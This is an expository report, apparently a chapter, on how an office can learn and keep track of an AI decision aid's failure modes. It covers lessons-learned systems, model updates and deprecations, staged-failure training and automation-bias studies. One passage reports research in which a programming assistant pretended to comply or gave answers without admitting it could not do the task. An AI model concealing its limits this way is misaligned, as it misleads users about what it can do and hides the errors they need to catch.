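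NASA set up its Lessons Learned Information System in 1994 to keep the agency from having to "relearn" the lessons of the past, according to the GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001). NASA required project managers to review and apply earlier lessons throughout a project and to submit significant new ones. Several of its centres and key programmes also kept separate systems for their own staff, according to the GAO's follow-up audit, *NASA* (2002). The GAO praised NASA's new plan for managing knowledge but said the agency needed a leader to coordinate its efforts to teach managers about lessons learned.

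Ten years later NASA's inspector general examined the system again. *NASA IG*, a news article about that audit, reports that the auditors surveyed 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects NASA started between January 2005 and May 2011. Only 16 of the 28 project managers (57%) had used the system, and 12 (43%) had contributed to it. The managers described it as outdated, hard to use and short of information relevant to their projects. It had cost $782,000 to run in the previous year, according to Route Fifty's *Is NASA's knowledge management program obsolete?* (2012).

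These complaints probably reinforced one another. If managers don't contribute, the entries become outdated, which gives managers less reason to consult them and even less to add to them. The requirement to take part did not stop this. Using the system once counted as use in the survey, so 57% may overstate how much managers relied on it.

NASA also runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which is voluntary and receives more than 100,000 reports a year. The two systems serve different people, so the comparison is loose, but a few differences probably matter. A pilot who reports to ASRS can gain protection from a penalty, whereas a project manager who wrote up a lesson got little in return. ASRS has staff who read every report and share what they learn, including through a monthly newsletter with more than 33,000 email subscribers. Project managers had to look for lessons themselves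 while busy with their projects.

An organization can also forget because people leave. Suppose each analyst has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. If only one analyst knows about the agency confusion, she has about a 33% chance of still being there after five years. If three know, the chance that at least one is still there is about 70%. Even if all 20 know at the start, only six or seven of them will probably remain after five years, working with 13 or 14 newer colleagues who may never have heard of the problem.

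Newcomers will not learn about a failure this rare from their own work, because a single analyst cannot expect to notice it within a year. Analysts who stay may forget it, as drivers forgot the limits they had read about but never encountered. An office could address both problems by reviewing its list of failures with each new analyst in the first week and with everyone once a year. A list of ten entries might take half an hour to review.

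Once the vendor has fixed a fault, reading the lesson about it only wastes time, so the owner should remove that lesson from the list that analysts read. The office should still keep its old records, since a client may question a memo that an analyst wrote with an earlier version of the aid. ECMWF greys out old entries instead of deleting them, because they still matter to anyone who studies archived forecasts.

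### Signs that a routine is dead

A record system can stay online for years after people have stopped using it. The office could watch for several signs.

| Sign | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks without a new record | People have stopped filing | Whether audits still find errors |
| People report known faults as new | They don't read the list | Whether they can find the right entry |
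| Two analysts file most of the records | The others have given up, or these two handle the hardest questions | Records per 100 questions for each analyst |
| No entry has changed for months | The list has no active owner | Who last tested an entry |
| Audits find a failure mode that has no entry | People don't notice it or don't file it | How many analysts had seen it |
| Analysts follow a rule but cannot explain it | The rule has become separated from its record | Whether the failure still occurs |

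A lack of records is easy to interpret because the office knows roughly how many to expect. With an average of three a week, a week without any should happen by chance about 5% of the time, and two in a row about once in 400. If audits still find that about 6% of answers are wrong, the analysts have almost certainly stopped noticing errors or stopped recording them. To find out which, the manager can ask them about wrong answers in the past week. If they remember several that are not on file, they have stopped recording errors, and if they remember none, they have probably stopped noticing them.

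She would probably do better to shorten the form, tell each person who files a record what came of it, and cut the list to the few entries that would change what an analyst does this week. NASA's experience suggests that reminding everyone that filing is compulsory would achieve little.

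## What happens to the lessons when the tool is updated

If the vendor replaces the model behind the aid, even a well-kept list of the failures the office has found may include faults that no longer exist and omit new ones.

### A more accurate aid, a worse result

An update can lower the quality of the office's work even if it makes the aid more accurate. Suppose one question in ten combines two jurisdictions. The old version handled these as well as other ordinary questions. The new version often gets them wrong but does better on everything else.

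| Type of question | Questions a week | Old error rate | New error rate | Wrong answers, old | Wrong answers, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rule changes | 50 | 24% | 4% | 12 | 2 |
| Two jurisdictions | 50 | 4% | 24% | 2 | 12 |
| Other | 400 | 4% | 3% | 16 | 12 |
| All | 500 | 6% | 5.2% | 30 | 26 |

The analysts have learned to check every answer about a rule change and accept the rest. With the old version, they caught 12 errors a week and accepted 18. If they keep the same habit with the new version, they catch 2 and accept 24. If a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one costs 16 cents, the office's weekly earnings fall from $14.40 to $13.20. If a wrong answer costs 80 cents, they fall from $2.88 to a loss of $2.16.

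Once the analysts move their checks to the two-jurisdiction questions, they earn $15.20 a week, or $6.24 with the higher penalty, which is more than they ever earned with the old version. The update therefore lowers their earnings only until they learn the new failure mode. An analyst working alone would need a long time to learn it, because she asks two or three such questions a week and notices a wrong answer about once in eight weeks. The office as a whole notices two or three wrong answers a week and records one or two, so whoever reads the records would probably see the pattern within a month.

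Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), the researchers behind the Marvin experiment, also studied how to train a model so that its updates do less of this damage. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* introduces the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with users' earlier experience, and reports that current training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. Ordinary training aims for as many right answers as possible, so a new model can fix ten errors and introduce five without anyone choosing which five. The researchers propose adding a penalty for new errors, meaning cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A high penalty may reduce accuracy.

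Users also differ in what they have learned to trust. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user. In one test, each "user" was a category of people in a dataset, such as husbands or unmarried people, and the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy improved by 3.9% to 60.5%. But only a developer can use these methods, and the office buys its aid from a vendor with thousands of customers, who doesn't know what each of them has learned to trust.

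### How people respond when quality drops

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 100 people each made 30 chess decisions. For each decision, they chose a move alone, then made a final choice after seeing an AI system's advice. After the 20th decision, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% for some participants and rose from 20% to 80% for others.

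| Decisions | Quality of the advice | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 32.8% |

Right after the drop, people did about as badly as if they had followed the advice every time, then recovered about a quarter of what they had lost. The moves they chose on their own showed no comparable change, so tiredness or harder positions probably don't explain the fall. Of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough to compare, only about 8% returned to 90% of their earlier level in the last five decisions.

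That last figure probably makes people look less adaptable than they are. Good advice had raised their earlier scores, and anyone who stopped following the AI had to rely on her own chess skill. People also had only ten decisions in which to adjust. The paper is a preprint that recruited no new participants. Few updates would make a tool as bad as this one became.

On the other hand, so large a drop should be easy to notice. The office's new version is much worse on one kind of question, but much better on another and slightly better on the rest. An analyst who sees a slightly lower error rate overall has much less reason to change her habits. Liu also points out that a shared model can mislead many team members in the same way. An update reaches all 20 analysts at once, so none of them has a colleague who already knows the new version.

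### How often the model changes

AI models replace one another quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, examined which model had the highest score on its index of more than 50 benchmarks (Jaeho Lee, 2 July 2026). GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some leads would be longer if it counted only clear differences.

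When a new model takes the lead, an office's tool may not change, because the new leader often comes from a different company and the office's vendor may keep the old model for months. The tool can also change even if its model doesn't, when the vendor rewrites the instructions it gives the model or changes the documents the tool can search.

Retirement dates are a better guide to how long a version can last. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and it plans to keep most current models for at least a year after release. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the release date in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialized variants and sometimes only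 two weeks for previews. But on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027.

These dates matter to whoever builds the aid, but the office may never see them. Both companies recommend a replacement for each model in their notices and advise customers to test it, but they don't list the kinds of question the replacement handles worse. A list of known faults like ECMWF's would be more useful to an analyst.

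The time between versions limits what the office can learn by using the tool. The confusion between the two agencies makes one answer in 1,000 wrong. If analysts notice one error in five, as assumed earlier, they would notice this one about once in every 5,000 answers. If the vendor switched to each new leader, the version would change about every seven weeks.

| Time between versions | Uses | Chance of noticing it once | Chance of noticing it three times |
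|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 3,500 | 50% | 3% |
| 25 weeks | 12,500 | 92% | 46% |
| 50 weeks | 25,000 | 99% | 88% |

If the tool changes every seven weeks, the office has an even chance of not noticing the confusion before the version is replaced. When it does notice, it takes about three weeks on average, which leaves four weeks to use the lesson. The logistics planners whose system kept changing had a similar difficulty. But the office's figures are a worst case, because they assume that no lesson carries over to the next version.

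### Testing a new version with old failures

The office can use its failure records to check which lessons still hold after an update. After a year it has about 150 records, which the owner of the list has merged into ten entries. For each entry she has 30 questions with known answers, saved from when she confirmed the failure. She puts all 300 questions to the new version and compares its answers with those on file. At two minutes per question, this takes 10 hours.

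She should not simply rerun the 150 recorded questions. Each is on file because the aid got it wrong once, and a language model may answer the same question differently the next time. If the aid gets a type of question wrong a quarter of the time, it could answer about three-quarters of those recorded questions correctly on a second try, even without an update. A manager who saw that result would think the vendor had fixed most of the faults.

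Rerunning old failures also won't reveal new ones. In the example above, the new version fails on a type of question that the old version answered well, so the owner also needs to rerun questions the old version got right, which the random audits include. If she reruns 300 audited questions, about 30 will combine two jurisdictions. The old version got about one of those wrong, and the new one will get about seven wrong. That difference is large enough to notice if somebody sorts the errors by type.

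Both sets of questions need upkeep. If a threshold has risen from 40,000 to 45,000 since the audit, the new version's correct answer will look like an error. If the office has sent its records to the vendor, the vendor may have trained the new version on those questions, so the owner should replace some of them at each update.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before they switch. The hospitals that tested Epic's second sepsis model similarly kept the first one running in the background. The office has to make this comparison while the old version is still available. It should also keep its questions and answers in its own files, because OpenAI plans to close its own service for running such tests on 30 November 2026.

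### Which lessons carry over

Before the results are in, the owner can make a rough guess about each lesson from what it depends on.

| Lesson | What it depends on | Likely to carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The aid gives old figures for recently changed rules | The date at which its knowledge ends | Yes, but the date moves |
| It confuses two agencies with one abbreviation | An ambiguity in the question | Quite possibly |
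| It misreads dates on one particular form | A quirk of the version | Probably not |
| Writing out the agency's full name helps | How the version reads questions | Unclear, but it does no harm |
| It is wrong on 24% of rule-change questions | A measurement of the old version | No |
| Analysts skip the sources when several memos are due | The analysts | Yes |

The first lesson is easy to misjudge because a new version may answer all the old test questions correctly and still give outdated figures for whatever has changed since. The owner should add questions about the latest amendments before she deletes the entry.

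### Telling people, and checking more for a while

The owner then tells the analysts what she found. A useful message might read, "The aid changed on Monday. It now handles rule changes well, but it got 7 of 30 two-jurisdiction questions wrong, so check those." The drivers who had read a correct description of their cruise control kept trusting it when they met its problems, and a specific notice could likewise help the analysts keep trusting the aid.

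A general warning to distrust the new version would be much less useful. Liu also reanalysed a study in which 244 people judged art with AI advice that was wrong in 5 of 24 cases. In those five cases, people were right 51.2% of the time before they saw the advice and 34.0% afterwards. Those who best resisted the wrong advice tended to do worse in the other 19 cases, where the advice was right. Among 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, wrong advice did less damage, and the link between resisting bad advice and missing good advice was weaker. The office's analysts may be more like the dermatology group, but even they would probably miss some good advice if they rejected more answers indiscriminately.

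For the first three weeks, the office could also double its random audit from 100 answers a week to 200. It should set the end date in advance, since people's trust tends to return within days whether or not the tool has improved. The 600 audited answers would clearly show the trouble with two jurisdictions, but they would have only a 45% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

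| Step | Time per release | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record the version and date | A few minutes | Changes that the vendor doesn't announce |
| Rerun the listed failures | 10 hours | New failures |
| Rerun 300 audited questions | 10 hours | Failures rarer than about one in 100 |
| Sort the lessons | 1 hour | Wrong guesses, until the reruns correct them |
| Announce the changes | 2 hours | Analysts who don't read the message |
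| Double the audit for three weeks | 50 hours | Most rare failures |

The total is about 73 hours, which would average about 10 hours a week with a new version every seven weeks. The office could save most of that time by doubling the audit only when the reruns turn up new errors. To catch unannounced changes, somebody could ask the aid the same 20 questions every Monday. This would take about 40 minutes a week, though a language model's answers can vary a little without any update.

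### Holding a version fixed

If the vendor allows it, the office can stay with one version and do all this once a year. Its lessons then last longer, and it has time to find rarer failures. The simplest cost is the improvement it misses, which in the example is worth 80 cents a week, or $3.36 with the higher penalty.

A version that is not updated also gets worse over time at questions about a changing world. If its knowledge ends in January, analysts will ask about more and more rules that have changed since then. Suppose such questions rise from 50 a week to 100. At the same error rates, the aid would give 40 wrong answers a week instead of 30. The random audit would reveal this increase, but the failure list would not, because the failure mode is already known.

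Even a model that has not changed may not behave exactly as before. In the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed three settings that control how much a language model's answers vary. Software that still sets them gets an error with that version, so a vendor that relied on them has to change the aid.

When a fixed version is retired, the change is larger. OpenAI recommends that users of GPT-5 move straight to GPT-6.1 Sol, skipping several models, so more of an office's lessons are likely to be out of date at once. Moving every 25 weeks may be a reasonable compromise. It would take the office up to 146 hours a year and still give it a 92% chance of noticing the agency confusion at least once with each version.

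## Training people on failures before they meet them at work

An analyst who uses one version of the aid for 25 weeks has only about a 12% chance of noticing that it confuses the two agencies. A trainer could tell her about the error in five minutes, show her examples of it, or stage it and see whether she catches it. Experiments suggest that people learn different things from each method.

### Telling people about the limits

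*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) reports on 78 drivers who used adaptive cruise control in a simulator. The researchers taught everyone how to switch the system on and adjust it, but explained its functions and limits in detail to only half. On a knowledge test before the main drives, those who got the detailed explanation averaged 93% and the others 66%.

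The cruise control then failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car that had drifted to one side of its lane. The informed drivers were more likely to switch the system off for the motorcycle, but not for the other two. When drivers switched it off, the informed ones acted sooner in all three situations and stayed farther from the obstacle. There were few collisions, but the less informed drivers had more of them.

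Some of these differences probably existed before the training, because the researchers assigned drivers to the two groups based on a questionnaire about their earlier experience with adaptive cruise control. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety concludes that a modest amount of information was enough to produce large differences, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of earlier experience.

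Carney and colleagues used the same test and driving situations with the car owners they followed for 24 weeks, so training can be compared with ownership.

| Measure | Basic instructions | Six months of ownership | Detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | 66% | 74.9% | 93% |
| Reaction to the car at the side of its lane | Slower | Fast | Fast |
| Reaction to the motorcycle | Slower | Slower | Fast |
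| Reaction to the work zone | Slower | Not clearly different from either group | Fast |

After six months of driving, the owners had closed only about a quarter of the gap between their first score and the informed group's. This comparison is also imperfect, because the three groups came from two studies and the informed drivers had been chosen partly for their experience. Still, a trainer can probably teach more about a tool's limits in an hour than most people learn on their own in months.

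The owners knew from the start what the system does, and mostly had to learn its limits. An office could likewise spend little training time on what its aid is for. After a day of use, an analyst knows that it answers questions about regulations, but probably not that it gives old figures for recently changed rules.

### Examples that show where the boundary lies

An analyst who knows that the aid is bad at recent rule changes must still recognize when a question involves one. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a preprint about how people learn to judge claims with an AI assistant's help, cites research showing that people seldom notice without prompting that a rule they know applies to a new case. A client who asks about pension contributions will not mention that the threshold changed in January. Examples can show an analyst what such questions look like.

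If a trainer shows three wrong answers and all three concern pensions, an analyst may conclude that the aid is bad at pensions. The Marvin player who at first suspected only the red circles made a similar mistake. The trainer could instead show a wrong answer about a new pension rule, a wrong answer about a new customs rule, and a right answer about an old pension rule. The customs example shows that the problem is not limited to pensions, and the right answer shows that the aid can handle pensions when the rule has not changed.

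People also seem to learn more from examples if they have to work something out. Trattner cites research that working out an answer teaches more than receiving it, and that even a failed attempt teaches something if the right answer follows. In three experiments on judging the nutrients in meals, people learned from a correct explanation that came after their own answer. When they answered and then saw an AI system's recommendation and explanation, they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. So the trainer should let each analyst decide whether the aid's answer is right before explaining the error, and should not rely on the aid for the explanation.

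Trattner also proposes an exercise that people can't complete by copying an assistant's verdict. The learner sees a claim, the evidence for it and several possible changes to how researchers gathered that evidence, and has to pick the one that would change the right verdict. An office version might start with a question that the aid answered correctly and ask which of four changes should make an analyst doubt the answer:

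- The client earns twice as much.
- The threshold changed last month.
- The memo is due tomorrow.
- The question is three sentences longer.

An analyst can answer an exercise question only by knowing the conditions under which the tool fails. Trattner has simulated the effect of such exercises but has no data from people, so the office would be trying an untested method. Each question would take only a few minutes.

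Examples of failures give people little practice at noticing errors, because people usually know that something is wrong with an example. An analyst at work has to notice the error among hundreds of right answers that look just like it.

### Staged failures

In a staged failure, trainers make the tool give a wrong answer or miss a problem, and the trainee has to catch it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this in 2008 with 24 engineering students. They used the spacecraft simulation that Manzey and colleagues later used to study the effects of one early failure. The aid was meant to raise an alarm when something broke and to propose a diagnosis.

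Every student learned to find faults by hand and heard an explicit warning to cross-check the aid because it could fail. Half then practised for an hour with an aid that caught all ten faults, and the other half with one that missed two of the ten. The researchers made the second group write down every fault they found and told them afterwards how they had done, so nobody could overlook the faults the aid had missed.

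In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults out of 14 and gave a wrong diagnosis for another.

| Event in the test | Warning only | Warning and two staged misses |
|---|---|---|
| First fault the aid missed | 80% of students failed to catch it | 18.2% failed to catch it |
| Second fault the aid missed | 22.2% failed to catch it | 18.2% failed to catch it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

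With groups this small, 80% is about eight students, but the difference at the first missed fault is still too large to put down to chance. It suggests that the warning alone did little. Students who had seen the staged misses also looked at the gauges about a third more often while the aid reported no problem.

By the second missed fault, the difference had almost disappeared. A single real failure seems to have taught the other students what the staged ones would have taught them an hour earlier. Organizations can't always rely on real failures to teach this, because some go unnoticed. In the simulator, a missed fault eventually pushed a reading such as oxygen far outside its normal range. An analyst who copies an outdated threshold into a memo may never discover the mistake, so she has much more to gain from a staged failure than those students did.

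The training had no effect on how students handled the wrong diagnosis. The aid they had practised with sometimes missed faults, but its diagnoses were always correct, and they seem to have learned to expect this. On average, students checked only about 60% of the gauges needed to confirm a diagnosis, whether or not they had seen the staged misses.

Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment had the opposite result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in a related experiment, where some had seen the aid fail in training. In the experiment with staged misses, 75% did. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, so training probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

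People who see one function of a tool fail do not lose confidence in the rest. Lee and See would call this functional specificity, and the office wants it from its analysts. But an analyst who has practised on outdated thresholds may check every threshold carefully and still never look for a court case that the aid left out. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function a tool has.

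A session for the office might contain 12 answers, including 4 wrong ones that each show a different failure mode. At ten minutes an answer, it would take an analyst two hours. In ordinary work she notices about one error in every 83 questions, so she would need about 13 weeks to notice four, and they might all be of the same kind. Training all 20 analysts would take 40 hours of their time, plus the trainer's time to prepare the answers. Most of the answers could come from the questions the office has already saved to test each new version.

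### Rare cases in the first hour

Staged failures can also give people months' worth of experience in less time by making rare events common. In a study of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) tested this with 16 people who had never used adaptive cruise control. Each person drove in a simulator four times, about a week apart, and met five test situations on each drive. One group met only routine situations, such as a slow vehicle ahead. The other also met rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes.

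Both groups understood the system better after each session, but the group that practiced only routine situations took four sessions to reach the level the other group reached after one. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so earlier experience probably doesn't explain the difference, though it could have in the 2020 study. Both groups drove the same number of times, which suggests that the content of the practice mattered more than the amount.

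With only sixteen people, a few quick learners in one group could have produced much of the difference. The study measured understanding with a survey, so it does not show whether the better-informed drivers would have reacted sooner. The result is still plausible, because an office may need to use a tool thousands of times to meet a rare failure by chance, but a trainer who already knows about the failure can include it in the first session.

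Training can only cover failures that somebody in the organization or at the vendor already knows about. Those failures also belong to a particular version of the tool, so the office would have to update its training whenever the vendor changed the model.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Dietrich Manzey worked on both the review and the experiment with staged misses, which came out two years earlier, so he knew about the experiment. The review and the experiment are consistent if "prevent" means "eliminate completely".

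Instructions alone did very badly in the experiment, as expected from the review. Staged misses cut the share of students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed from 80% to 18.2%, but did not eliminate the problem. In the later spacecraft experiment, too, a few students followed wrong advice even after seeing the aid fail.

People also follow wrong advice for reasons that training them to check may not address. Manzey and colleagues distinguish people who don't check everything, people who see contradictory information but discount it, and people who look at the information without taking it in. In the experiment with staged misses, about four-fifths of those who followed the wrong diagnosis hadn't looked at all the gauges they needed, while the other fifth had. Seeing the aid fail may persuade more people to look at all the gauges, but it is less clear that it helps those who look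 at them and still follow the aid.

The driving studies also fit the review's other claim, that simple practice does not cure complacency. The car owners had plenty of simple practice and learned fairly little. The drivers who learned quickly in the 2023 study practised on situations chosen to show them the system's limits.

An organization should therefore expect training to reduce automation bias without removing it. If training raised the share of wrong answers that the office's analysts notice from 20% to 50%, which would be a very good result, they would still miss 15 a week. A second person would still need to check any memo that could cost a client a lot of money.

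### How a warning wears off

The students in the experiments took their test soon after the training, but an analyst has to remember hers for months. Trattner's model includes a formula for how people combine what they have heard about an assistant's accuracy with what they see:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + *m*) / (κ + *n*)

Here ρ₀ is the stated reliability, *n* is the number of answers the person has seen since, and *m* is how many of those were right. κ (kappa) is the weight of the statement, measured in answers. If κ is 10, the person treats the statement as if she had already seen 10 answers, with a share ρ₀ of them right.

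Suppose a trainer tells an analyst that the aid is wrong on 24% of questions about recent rule changes, and κ is 10. The warning then counts as 10 answers, of which 2.4 were wrong. If the aid's next 30 answers about rule changes all look right to her, the formula lowers her estimate of the error rate to 2.4 out of 40, or 6%. At two or three such questions a week, this takes about 12 weeks.

| Weight of the warning (κ) | At the start | After 10 answers (4 weeks) | After 30 answers (12 weeks) | After 125 answers (50 weeks) |
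|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 24% | 12% | 6% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 24% | 18% | 12% | 4.6% |

The table assumes that she notices none of the errors, although about 7 of the 30 answers would be wrong. In Trattner's model, people receive a correct explanation after every answer, so they always find out when the assistant was wrong, whereas an analyst usually doesn't find out. If she noticed one in 12 errors, the proportion in the office's log of rule-change errors, and κ were 10, her estimate after 30 answers would be about 7.5%.

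The warning stops affecting her decisions long before she forgets it. With the 16-cent penalty and κ at 10, her estimate falls below the break-even point of 20% after three answers that look right, which takes just over a week. With κ at 30, it takes seven answers, or about three weeks. With the 80-cent penalty, the break-even point is much lower, so the warning keeps affecting her decisions for about 16 weeks with κ at 10 and nearly a year with κ at 30. People are therefore likely to stop acting soonest on warnings about errors with small penalties, which probably does little harm.

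An analyst who checks every answer about a rule change finds that about a quarter are wrong, so her estimate of the error rate stays near 24%. If she is too busy to check for the first few weeks, each error she misses makes the warning from training seem exaggerated, and she becomes less likely to check later. The weeks just after training therefore matter most, and the office could require checks on rule-change answers during that time.

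The model has not been tested on people. Trattner's paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in October 2026, and its results come from simulations with assumed values of κ. Simulated people checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, 40% when they heard that it sometimes erred but never saw an error, and 57% when they also saw errors. The warning alone improved their later judgment about half as much as a warning with real errors when κ was between 2 and 10, and about four-fifths as much when κ was between 20 and 30. These figures depend on the assumptions, but the experiment with staged misses also found that seeing failures did more than hearing about them.

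The office could estimate κ for its own analysts. If a trainer tells an analyst that the error rate is 24%, and she puts it at 12% after seeing 10 answers that all looked right, she has given the trainer's statement as much weight as the 10 answers, so κ is about 10. An estimate from one analyst would be very rough, but an average over 20 might be good enough to decide how often to repeat the warning.

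### How staged errors can overshoot

By the same formula, a training session can also make people too suspicious. Suppose κ is 10 and a trainer tells an analyst that the aid is wrong 6% of the time overall. She then works through the session in which 4 of 12 answers are wrong. If she treats those answers as ordinary, her estimate of the error rate rises to (0.6 + 4) / 22, or about 21%. With the 16-cent penalty, she would start checking everything, including the ordinary questions on which the aid is wrong only 4% of the time.

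Back at work, she notices errors in 1.2% of answers, so her estimate of the error rate falls. She is too suspicious for just under three weeks, or about 68 questions, until her estimate reaches the true rate of 6%. It then keeps falling, to about 2.5% after 12 weeks, and she becomes too trusting.

The trainer can reduce the first problem by telling analysts that the session contains far more errors than normal, and by explaining which type of question each error occurs on. An analyst who learns that the aid fails on new rules has no reason to doubt its other answers. The second problem will return whatever the trainer says, because it comes from errors that the analyst doesn't notice at work.

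Training people to judge answers may help them for longer than warnings do. Trattner cites studies in which school lessons or a podcast taught people rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, and the rules still helped them a year later. The effects of other methods, such as correcting particular false claims, faded within weeks or months where researchers measured how long they lasted. An analyst who has learned to check the date of the last amendment before relying on a figure can do this with any version of the aid, and may keep the habit after forgetting the exact error rate.

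Spreading the training out may also help. In Trattner's simulations, judgment 90 days later was only 1.6 percentage points better after three practice sessions a week apart than after the same practice in one session. But the office could make this change without adding training time, by splitting its two-hour session into three sessions of 40 minutes.

### Planted errors and feedback at work

An organization can continue the training at work by planting errors among the real cases. Airport security systems do this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. An office whose analysts use a decision aid could occasionally replace one of the aid's answers with a wrong one and see whether the analyst catches it.

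Suppose the office plants 10 errors a week, or one in 50 answers, and tells each analyst as soon as she accepts one. Each analyst would meet a planted error about every two weeks. The analysts would learn of those 10 errors as well as the 6 real ones they notice, so the error rate they see would rise from 1.2% to about 3.2%, still well below the true 6%. The office would need to plant about 24 errors a week to bring that rate up to 6%, and analysts would probably resent it.

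Planting errors would also let the office measure the noticing rate with little work, because it knows which answers it changed. After ten weeks it would have planted 100 errors. If analysts caught 20, the estimated noticing rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. The random audit gives a somewhat tighter estimate after the same ten weeks, but takes about 17 hours a week.

The planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. If a trainer invents obvious mistakes, analysts will catch most of them, and both the analysts and the manager will overestimate how well the analysts notice errors. The best source is the office's own records of wrong answers, especially those that somebody found only by accident. An analyst might also dismiss a real error as a planted one and not record it. A planted error must never reach a client, so the office needs a way to warn the analyst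 before she finishes the memo.

The office can get some of the same benefit without deceiving anyone. Its random audit finds about 6 wrong answers a week, and analysts have usually missed about 5 of them. If the auditor showed each missed error to the analyst who had accepted it, analysts would learn of about 11 errors a week instead of 6. This would take a few minutes per error, and the examples would be real mistakes the aid had made on the analysts' own questions.

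## How far the learning can be shortened for AI reasoning aids

Planted errors and corrected answers teach analysts about failures that somebody has already found, so to shorten the learning further, an office also has to find failures faster. How much time it can save depends on what people learn about a language model just by using it, and the evidence so far suggests they learn rather little.

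### What people learn from using a language model

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied 182 university students who used ChatGPT on quizzes in autumn 2023. For half an hour, ChatGPT replaced the fellow students who normally helped them in their study groups. Each of the 315 conversations covered one quiz problem.

The students followed ChatGPT's advice in 30 of the 56 conversations where it was factually wrong (54%) and in 131 of the 212 where its answer was correct and relevant (62%). The difference could easily be chance, so the students may not have been telling good advice from bad at all. Both percentages are rough because another language model, GPT-4o, labelled the conversations, and it agreed with human experts only a little over 85% of the time on fewer than 30 conversations.

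Students still got the problem wrong in 66 of the 131 conversations where they followed correct and relevant advice.

Almost half of the students (87) used ChatGPT for one problem and then stopped. Of these, 58 (67%) got the problem wrong, compared with 54% in all the other conversations. This fits the hot stove effect, though weaker students may also have made more mistakes and given up sooner. Only three students used it exactly twice and succeeded both times. Half an hour is too short to show what people learn over months.

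People who keep using a model have to guess from the answers they have seen how it will do on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses about 19,000 such guesses. People estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. Wrong answers affected them more than right ones. A program trained on the guesses predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

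A more capable model can do worse in practice when people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. People see that the first model is limited and give it only the arithmetic questions, which it gets right. They assume that the second can do any mathematics and give it all 300 questions, and it gets 100 wrong. If a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one costs 16, the first model earns $4 and the second loses $8.

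Vafa and colleagues also compared eight real models' performance with people's guesses. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best when a user would rely on any answer she thought more likely right than wrong, and worst when she needed to be 99% sure. In the 99% case, though, the eight scores were close, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models are now old and people saw only one answer before guessing, so the result is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

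An analyst who sees the aid solve a difficult pension calculation may reasonably expect it to know the current pension threshold, but she would be wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, people who had seen a tool fail on the simplest diagrams bid 23 cents to use it, and those who had seen it fail on the most complex ones bid 25 cents. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, but the two-cent difference could be due to chance.

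The model's reply can also hide a limit. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) looked at real conversations in which people asked a model for something it could not do. Sometimes the model refused or qualified its answer, which shows the user where the limit is. In other cases it pretended to comply or attempted the task without mentioning any problem. If an analyst asks about last month's amendment and the aid gives the old figure without comment, the analyst does not learn of the limit, even though the question could have revealed it.

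Users may also explain errors away. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) cites research in which people who thought of a machine as a social actor forgave its "missteps" and considered it as reliable as before.

### What experienced users approve

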